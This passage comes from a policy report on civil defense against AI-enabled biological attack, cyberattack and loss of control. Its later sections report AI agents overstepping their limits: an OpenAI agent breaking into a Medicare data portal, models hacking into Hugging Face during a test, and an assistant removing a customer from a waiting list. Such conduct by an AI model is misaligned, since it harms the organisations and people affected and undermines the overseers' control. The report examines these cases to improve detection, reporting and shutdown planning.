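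The effect on an epidemic depends on how many rooms have the equipment. Suppose each infected person infects an average of 2.5 others, 80% of them through indoor air. If every room improved as much as this one and airborne infections fell in proportion, the average would drop to 2.5 × (0.2 + 0.8/6), or about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. If only half of the airborne infections happened in improved rooms, the average would drop to about 1.7, and the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly.

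Ultraviolet lamps mounted near the ceiling, with the beam above people's heads, have been used to disinfect air since the 1930s. The clearest demonstration came from a hospital in Lima, where Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. The disease infected 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air and 9.5% of those that breathed air treated by the lamps. Trials in people are harder because people move between rooms. Lamps in Philadelphia-area schools seemed to protect children from measles in the 1940s, but later school trials found much less protection, probably because the children infected each other elsewhere. In a trial in South Australian care homes, published in 2025, infections were about 9% lower with ultraviolet appliances running, a difference too small to rule out chance.

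Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, barely penetrates the outer layer of skin, so lamps can shine directly on an occupied room. Eadie and colleagues found in 2022 that the lamps removed 98% of airborne bacteria from a room-sized test chamber within five minutes. The light also produces some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms still need ventilation. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $754,525 for a study at the University of Pretoria. The technology most needs large trials that count human infections.

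Equipping every American commercial building would cost about $180 billion, assuming $20 per square meter for about 9 billion square meters of floor space. That is more than 200 times the cost of the respirators, and it would break even if it saved 18,000 lives. Cleaner air would also prevent infections in years without an attack. Influenza killed between 12,000 and 52,000 Americans a year in the 2010s. If the equipment prevented 3,000 of those deaths annually, it would pay for itself in six years, not counting upkeep. Much influenza spreads at home, so 3,000 may be optimistic. Starting with hospitals, care homes and schools would cost far less and would test whether that number is realistic.

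### Faster vaccines

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. Manufacturers can change the instructions without rebuilding the factory. In January 2020 scientists settled on the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. Most of the 11 months between design and authorization went to trials and manufacturing, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would save little time unless it also shortened those steps.

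The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund, wants to cut the time between sequencing a virus and authorizing a vaccine to 100 days by preparing designs, trial plans and factories for whole families of viruses. Its plan for 2022 to 2026 called for $3.5 billion. Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that having a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million additional deaths from COVID-19. If that estimate is even roughly right, the plan would be worth many times its cost in a single pandemic.

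Funding has been less dependable than the science. In August 2025, the US health department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, questioning how well such vaccines work against respiratory viruses. mRNA vaccines had recently proved effective against COVID-19, so even a recent disaster does not guarantee continued support.

Preparing by virus family also assumes that the attacker will use something similar to a known virus. Scientists have tried for four decades to make an HIV vaccine without success, and an engineered pathogen might be no easier to vaccinate against.

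A hundred days is also too long if nothing slows the spread. In the earlier example, 20,000 people are infected when the warning comes and infections double every three days, so most of the population would catch the disease long before the vaccine was ready. If respirators, cleaner air and staying home stretched the doubling time to 30 days, infections would grow only about tenfold in those 100 days, to 200,000. How much a fast vaccine helps therefore depends on these cheap physical measures.

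### Sealed shelters

Vaccines might not work at all against some organisms. Most of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that "mirror bacteria" built from the opposite forms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control them. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create them. Not creating them is by far the cheapest protection, but the recommendation doesn't bind someone who wants to cause harm.

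In the proposed shelters, a fan pushes air through a high-efficiency filter into a sealed room or tent, keeping the pressure inside slightly higher than outside so that leaks blow outward. The filter removes at least 99.97% of particles, including those of the size it catches least well, which is a protection factor of about 3,300. Two filters in a row would in theory raise the factor to 11 million. But if 0.1% of the incoming air bypassed the filters, the factor would fall below 1,000, so seals and doors matter more than a second filter.

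Like the thick walls of a fallout shelter, a filter is hard for an attacker to get around. But fallout fades, while bacteria that nothing eats could go on multiplying, so the occupants might need protection and sterile food and water for years. Somebody would have to go out in a protective suit to get more supplies, and there might be little food left to find if the organism also killed crops.

People have lived behind such barriers. David Vetter, a Texas boy born without a working immune system, spent nearly all of his 12 years in sterile plastic chambers before he died in 1984. A hospital, his family and a functioning economy kept him supplied. No one has tested whether a group could live this way without that support.

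One shelter designer would consider it a success if 70% of units worked in a crisis, and compares them to lifeboats, which also don't save everyone. If a shelter for four cost $10,000, each place would cost $2,500. If 70% of units worked and half of their occupants survived what followed, buying the shelters would break even at about a 1-in-1,400 chance of such a disaster. The cost and the proportion of occupants who would survive are both guesses, so it seems too early to buy shelters in bulk. Building a few and having volunteers live in them for several months would cost little and would replace some of the guesses with measurements.

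### Where the defenses differ

All six measures do badly on some of the seven questions from the beginning of this report, but three considerations separate them most clearly.

| Defense | Against an unknown pathogen | Use without an attack | What it asks of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Weak, unless the sequence resembles a listed one | Little | Nothing |
| Metagenomic sequencing | Strong in principle, speed unproven | Tracks ordinary outbreaks | Nothing until a warning |
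| Reusable respirators | Good if it is airborne | Hospital work, smoke, dust | Correct use, in time |
| Cleaner indoor air | Good if it spreads indoors | Fewer ordinary infections | Nothing |
| Rapid vaccines | Depends on finding a target | Vaccines for other diseases | Accepting an injection |
| Sealed shelters | Probably good while seals and supplies last | Almost none | Months or years inside |

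Cleaner indoor air is the best of these defenses because it needs no cooperation from the public and benefits people every winter. But the equipment is also the slowest and most expensive to install, and a requirement that covered only new buildings would take decades to work, like the Finnish shelter rule. Respirators could serve as a stopgap, since a government could buy them within a year or two at a small fraction of the cost.

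Pathogen sequencing and respirator stockpiles also fail differently when money runs out. A sequencing laboratory that can't afford consumables stops detecting anything within days, and its staff know at once. Stockpiled respirators keep working for years without funding, but nobody may notice when their filters expire. Detection therefore needs a guaranteed yearly budget, and the stockpile needs someone who is required to inspect it.

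## Defenses against AI-driven cyberattack and the failure of essential services

Researchers can measure AI's skill at cyberattack much better than its help with biological attack, because they can let a model attack a simulated company and see whether it breaks in. Skill at cyberattack is also more useful for defense, since finding a flaw in a program is a good part of fixing it, whereas knowing how to make a virus is little help in making a vaccine. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends mostly on how quickly people fix the flaws that models find.

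### What the models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder tests in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, used a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. By December, two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

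GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a test network in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A real company would be harder to attack, because the test network had no security staff and a setup error gave the model a head start. The models tested also lacked the cyber safeguards of their public versions. Still, at $50 a run, an attacker could target 10,000 companies for $500,000, and a 1% success rate would mean breaking into 100 of them.

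Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation that used real software and hardware.

| Difficulty of the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

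Attackers can already download open-weight models that are only somewhat weaker than closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The institute cautions that this does not predict how soon open models will match the jump in ability from Mythos Preview. If the same lag applied, they would match it between August and November 2026.

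### A head start for defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. By June, they had found more than 10,000 (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Outsiders cannot check how many of these the organizations fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting it to Anthropic's public record (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

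*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier trial with Mozilla, Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, nearly a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Results are much less encouraging for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in it.

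| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reported flaws had gone through the firms' review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, and some of those may be false alarms. It has also confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported, for lack of capacity.

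The share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed has risen slowly. It was 6% (97 of 1,596) on May 22, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and 12% by November. Between those dates, maintainers released about 23 fixes and received about 149 reports a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. Some reports will turn out to need no repair, so the true backlog is smaller.

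*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It found only 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's detailed ledger and compared them with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. VulnCheck's evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is stronger. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, curl's maintainers rejected 19, accepted six as minor and had not yet assessed nine. The service sends reports, without human review, to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle.

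VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest were very dangerous. But a successful program would also produce a low number, because its purpose is to repair flaws before attackers use them. The rise in entries marked as duplicates, from two to 1,670 in two months, is more worrying. Some of these may be bookkeeping, but others probably mean that someone else found the same flaw independently, as an attacker could.

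### Patching in hours

A software fix protects only those who install it, and it also reveals where the flaw was. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. AI makes delays in installing fixes more dangerous because it can quickly compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a related problem, which is that programmers sometimes fix a flaw in the version they are working on but not in the versions people use. Searching for these missing fixes used to be very hard and is now easy.

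After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Disconnecting a system that doesn't need the internet is cheap and protects it against flaws nobody has found yet.

Patching within hours can itself disrupt essential services if an update is faulty. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Installing each update on 1% of machines first and waiting an hour would catch most faults of that kind. Factory controllers and medical scanners are harder to patch quickly, because updates may need weeks of testing or the manufacturer may no longer issue fixes.

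### Rewriting software and proving it correct

Programmers can rule out whole classes of flaws instead of repairing them one at a time. Older languages such as C let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers use such mistakes to take control. Roughly two-thirds of the 95 or so flaws with public records on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors. Newer languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these errors.

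Google got most of the benefit of safer programming languages in Android without rewriting the old code. It used them for new code, and the share of Android's flaws that were memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This worked partly because people had already found many of the flaws in the older code. Models that can find flaws people missed may make the remaining old code more dangerous than Google's experience suggests.

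A mathematical proof can rule out mistakes of logic, which a safer language doesn't prevent. One such mistake on Anthropic's list let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would need more than 20,000 person-years. AI can now write long proofs that a computer checks, which should greatly reduce the work. People still have to specify what the program should do, and a proof gives no protection if the specification is wrong or the hardware doesn't work as expected.

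### Keeping services running by hand

Power companies, hospitals and shops also need to cope when an attack succeeds. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had people who knew how to use them.

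Colonial Pipeline was less prepared in May 2021, when ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) hit its office computers. The company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for about five days, and drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast. Regulators later alleged that the company had not planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart. George Franco, a retired army officer, makes the same criticism in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026).

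Paper is a poor substitute for computers in a hospital. When ransomware struck Ireland's health service in May 2021, staff went back to pen and paper, and full recovery took about four months even though the attackers handed over the decryption key within a week. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 older or disabled patients over six years. A usable offline copy of prescriptions and test results would probably help hospitals more than paper forms.

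Payments may be easier to keep working. In 2025, Sweden's central bank agreed with banks and retailers to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card without a network connection.

Existing plans mostly assume a single failure, with help available from elsewhere. *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025), published by MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, criticizes plans for treating attacks as isolated events instead of long outages with shortages. *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment*, by Sledjeski and Bristow, reports that a 2024 MITRE exercise also confirmed gaps in planning for backup communications. PACE is a military rule that every essential system should have primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods. The four methods help only if they don't fail together, but a mobile phone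 and an internet call may depend on the same cable.

The insurance market Lloyd's estimated in 2015 that a cyberattack on the power grid of the northeastern United States would cost the economy at least $243 billion. If manual controls and drills cost $500 million a year and prevented a tenth of that loss, they would break even if the chance of such an attack were about 1 in 49 a year. That is a fairly high probability for such a large attack, so the case for these measures also depends on the lives they would save and on their value in ordinary failures. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day without a cyberattack, and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside electricity helped restore it.

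### Encryption against a computer that nobody has built

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems, such as factoring huge numbers, that would take ordinary computers far too long to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to calculate, could solve these problems quickly, but nobody has yet built one large enough to do so.

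An enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch to new encryption takes y years and such a computer arrives in z years, some of the data is exposed whenever x + y > z. For example, medical records that must stay private for 20 years are at risk if the switch takes 10 years and the computer arrives in 25. Unlike the engineers who repaired the year 2000 fault, the people making this switch don't know their deadline.

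The American standards agency NIST started a public competition for quantum-resistant cryptography in 2016 and issued its first standards in 2024. The White House estimated that moving federal systems to such cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. If a quantum attack on unprotected systems would do $100 billion of damage, the move breaks even at a 7% chance that a quantum computer capable of the attack arrives in time to matter. Experts surveyed in 2024 put the chance of such a computer within ten years at roughly 19% to 34%, so the move looks worthwhile even if they somewhat overestimated that chance.

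The competition has also shown how easily new defenses can fail. Two candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, survived years of review before researchers broke them on ordinary computers in 2022. HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. It had not been deployed, so no systems needed replacing.

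On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on the mathematics of lattices. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might take 2^1000 steps, or about 10^301, and a quasi-polynomial one about 10^30.

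The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organizations to continue switching to the new methods. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. The advice makes sense because the older methods are certain to fail against a large quantum computer, while the new ones may not. The older methods may also have more immediate problems. That same week, American officials urged a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

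Since any encryption method might fail, being able to replace one quickly is almost as important as choosing a good one. If researchers broke one widely used method every 20 years, users would be exposed half the time if replacing it took ten years, but only 2.5% of the time if it took six months. A browser can get new encryption overnight, but an electricity meter may last 15 years and have no way to be updated. Buyers can require replaceable encryption in new equipment now, before anyone knows which method will fail. They can also use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST has approved a signature method that doesn't use lattices and chosen a backup for setting up encrypted connections that doesn't use them either. Systems that support several methods need safeguards against attackers who trick them into using the weakest.

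### Civil defense for cyberattack

Bristow and Lachow (2025), in *Past is Prologue*, argue that the United States should revive civil defense because a foreign government could disable several essential services at once for weeks or months. When a storm hits one region, the others can send help, but a cyberattack could hit every region, and the attackers could change their methods in response to repairs. Bristow and Lachow recommend public education and much more volunteer training. A federal program has taught 600,000 Americans first aid, fire safety and basic rescue. To match Taiwan's goal of one trained person for every 60 citizens, the program would need to train about 5.8 million.

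Those skills would be useful in many disasters but would not restart a water plant. If money is short, training a few thousand retired operators and electricians to run essential equipment by hand would probably do more against this threat. Franco's proposals are closer to household preparation, with generators, batteries, cash, and stored food and medicine. They favor people who can afford a generator, much as private fallout shelters favored people with a garden. Thomas and colleagues' 14 days of household supplies would cost less and reach more people.

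### Resilience as a national advantage

Governments may be more willing to pay for resilience if it makes their countries richer as well as safer. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, argues that resilience would do both. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents, because AI agents act fast inside systems that are already too complicated for anyone to foresee how failures will combine. The benefit that matters to a country is therefore what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents and attacks.

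Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI but loses 40% of it to such incidents. A second country gets the same technology two years later and loses only 10%. The first country is ahead until the end of year six, when each has kept $360 billion. After that, the second leads.

This argument is useful for finance ministers, but it rests on hypothetical scenarios. It also assumes that the first country's lead does not grow and that the second country gets the technology. If the first country used AI to improve its AI, or to dominate its rivals, the second might never catch up.

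A country that wants this advantage has to know how prepared it is. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring three things for each kind of AI risk. For cyberattack, the indicators might include:

- vulnerability: how much the country relies on digital services, and how many serious attacks it suffers
- coping capacity: how well it responds to incidents, how many security specialists it has and how quickly people install fixes
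- adaptive capacity: whether it is training more specialists, protecting essential services and adopting safer ways of writing software

In a trial assessment of Australia, Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index with usable detail and no standard for how much preparation is enough. They found the Global Health Security Index useful, but their framework could share that index's weakness of counting specialists and policies without showing whether they work under pressure. The speed at which people install software fixes is a better indicator because it measures something they do.

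### Can an attacker with the same models cancel the gain?

Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a particular model can find. If defenders get the model first and fix all 100, an attacker who gets it later finds nothing until programmers add new code. If they fix only 12, matching the repair rate for Anthropic's reports, the attacker can find up to 88. Early access therefore helps only to the extent that defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the same model, and they face the same problem again with each stronger model.

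Defenders have to pay to fix flaws as well as find them, but two advantages offset some of this extra cost. One fix protects everyone who installs it, and defenders can search a program for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker can reach it.

| Defense | How soon it helps | What an attacker with the same models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Once people install the repairs | Find the unrepaired flaws some months later |
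| Fast patching | Within hours or days | Study the fix and attack those who have not installed it |
| Safer or proven software | Over years | Look for flaws that the language or proof doesn't cover |
| Manual operation | After months of training | Very little, except attack many sites at once |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | Over about a decade | Search for weaknesses in the new mathematics |

Paying maintainers to repair software flaws probably gives the best return at the moment, because AI has made flaws cheap to find and repair is now the slowest step. If each repair cost $5,000, fixing all 4,458 reported flaws that were still unrepaired in November would cost about $22 million, less than 0.1% of the OpenAI Foundation's pledge.

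Manual operation is the hardest defense for an attacker's AI model to defeat, but a utility can easily lose the ability without noticing, because operators retire and their replacements may never have run the plant without its computers. A regulator could test for this by arriving unannounced and asking a water company to run one treatment plant by hand for a day.

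## Preparing for AI systems outside human control

Shelters work best against a danger that is brief and doesn't react to them. Fallout fades whether or not people shelter from it, and even an enemy who targeted evacuees would eventually run out of warheads. An AI system outside human control could change its behavior in response to a defense, and might have no reason to stop. Civil defense history therefore offers little guidance on physical protection from such a system, but more on warning, authority and supplies.

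### The limits of refuge

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future. Disempowered people might stay alive and even prosper. A refuge would not protect people from disempowerment, which might happen gradually as governments and companies handed decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back.

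A refuge helps against the other two outcomes only if its occupants can eventually come out. If a hostile system still controls the world outside, the refuge saves almost nobody in the end. The break-even probability then rises above 1, so building the refuge would not be worth the expense even if disaster were certain. A system able to defeat every government could presumably also find a few thousand people in bunkers.

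Refuges may still have some value in a disaster that is very deadly but not deliberate. It is much easier to argue that a disaster would be severe than that it would kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people are widely scattered and live in different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

### The case that most incidents would be recoverable

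Many failures may never come near those outcomes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes an AI system that deliberately works against human control from an accident in which several systems interact too fast for people to follow. In May 2010, for example, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 1,000 points, and the index recovered most of the loss within the hour. Separating the systems stops this kind of accident. Jackson's expectation of frequent AI accidents also fits this view.

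The incidents known so far have also been limited. In August, for example, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant couldn't undo the removal, but the harm was trivial.

A record of small incidents is a good reason to prepare for recoverable ones, which planners can do something about. It is weaker evidence that worse incidents won't happen. A system capable of taking lasting control might avoid the mistakes that would have revealed it, so the record would look much the same whether or not a large incident was possible.

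### The Medicare breach and other incidents of 2026

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI AI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

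| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| Staff find the email | September 11 | 84 |
| Staff confirm the flaw | September 15 | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | About September 19 | 92 |

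OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the breach for nine days.

Detection was the slowest step. Even if OpenAI had told the government on August 12, the report would have come almost eight weeks after the breach. The government's nine days were a smaller part of the delay, but they would matter a lot in an incident that was still spreading. A phone line staffed at night would have removed at least the first day and a half.

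A second incident shows the same weakness. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that OpenAI models had gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, during a test of their maximum cyber ability. People familiar with the investigation said the hacking went on for days and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). No single test score would have revealed the danger, which an expert quoted by Scimex attributed to a sequence of actions: the agent found a flaw, obtained credentials and moved through several systems.

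The two cases are better seen as unplanned drills in noticing and reporting, with poor results, than as loss of control. Regaining control was not extremely costly, so neither meets the definition.

### Reporting rules

On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date, so The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes the matter sound more settled than it is. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Under the plans described in Information Age's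 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator could penalize companies that fail to report cyber incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models. The government has not published the full review, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested that national security was the reason.

Other governments had already set deadlines. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified on that ground. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for such models allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under both the law and the code, the deadline is counted from when the company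 learns of the incident, which gives companies an incentive not to look hard for incidents.

The Australian review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. That could encourage more care, but it could also make a company's lawyers wary of the kind of retrospective search that uncovered the Medicare breach. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. A regulator could likewise punish late reporting much more heavily than an accident that a company finds and reports at once.

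The threshold for reporting matters as much as the deadline. A duty to report every misbehaving assistant would overwhelm officials with minor cases such as gym bookings, much as automated bug reports have overwhelmed software maintainers, while a duty limited to deaths would miss the early warnings. Unauthorized entry into somebody else's computer system is a fairly clear threshold between the two, and it would have covered both OpenAI incidents.

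### Emergency plans

Plans for what to do after a report are recent and mostly general. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early American proposal, included loss of control among its three scenarios. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs, that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments protect employees who raise concerns. They warn that a response may fail if the system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

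Gruetzemacher summarizes two 2026 studies from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization. In the first, Whittlestone and Hobbs analyze loss of control by asking whether a system's aims differ from what people intended, whether it accepts correction, and how much power it has. Officials can't easily judge the first two, but they can know which power stations, payment systems and weapons an AI system is connected to. In the second, Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone examine gaps in how the British government handles the risk.

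Gruetzemacher's own plan is the most specific about proportion, with three levels of response.

| Level | What the response would disrupt | Who would probably decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | The company that runs it |
| 1 | Many data centers, or parts of the communications network | National governments, acting together if possible |
| 2 | Power and production on a large scale | The highest political leaders |

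For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when share prices fall 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. These halts don't need a minister's approval. But automatic rules need testing too. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days, because investors rushed to sell before prices reached the limit.

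If an AI system deliberately works against people, Gruetzemacher wants officials to authorize each step of the response and keep it in force until they are confident the danger is over. The plan does not explain how anyone would detect or verify such an incident. Detection and verification were the steps that went worst in 2026, so for now the plan depends on an ability that the leading developer did not have.

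Britain's latest plans are mainly diplomatic. On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. The committee could decide soon, without a treaty, who in the government takes charge if a company reports an AI system outside human control.

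### Who could order a shutdown

Most existing emergency powers were written for other disasters. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make regulations lasting up to 30 days if an emergency has occurred or is about to occur. Ministers might struggle to show this when the only evidence is an ambiguous pattern in a company's records. A 1934 law lets an American president close communications facilities during war or the threat of war. The energy secretary can give orders to grid operators after the president declares a grid emergency, but that power is meant to keep electricity flowing.

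China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 at least lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In Australia, *Cyber Security Legislative Package* recommended that the explanatory notes to the country's emergency powers mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. This small change would spare officials from arguing during an incident about whether the law applied.

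A national order doesn't apply to a data center abroad. Chatham House suggests that international bodies prepare protocols they can activate without a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This would speed up consultation but couldn't force an unwilling government to act.

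Shutdown powers are also easy to abuse. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or elections. A power meant for AI emergencies should therefore expire quickly unless a legislature renews it.

### What a shutdown would cost

Turning off the power would kill people, while turning off one data center would mostly cost money. Anderson and Bell estimate that roughly 90 more people than usual died in New York City, which had about eight million residents, during a blackout of about a day in August 2003. At that rate, a similar blackout across the United States would kill about 3,800 people. A longer one would kill far more people per day, as hospitals ran out of generator fuel and households ran out of food and medicine.

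Suppose an uncontrolled system would kill a million people, and a shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it. If the alarm is real with probability p, ordering a shutdown saves 500,000 × p lives on average. The shutdown is worth ordering if that number exceeds the deaths it causes plus the lost output, counted as one life per $10 million. The United States produces about $85 billion a day, and the table assumes that half of this is lost for good. All the death counts except the 3,800 are invented.

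| Shutdown of the national power supply | Deaths caused | Lost output, in lives | How likely the alarm must be to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, few reserves | 3,800 | 4,250 | 1.6% |
| One day, good reserves | 1,000 | 4,250 | 1.1% |
| Two weeks, few reserves | 200,000 | 59,500 | 52% |
| Two weeks, good reserves | 20,000 | 59,500 | 16% |

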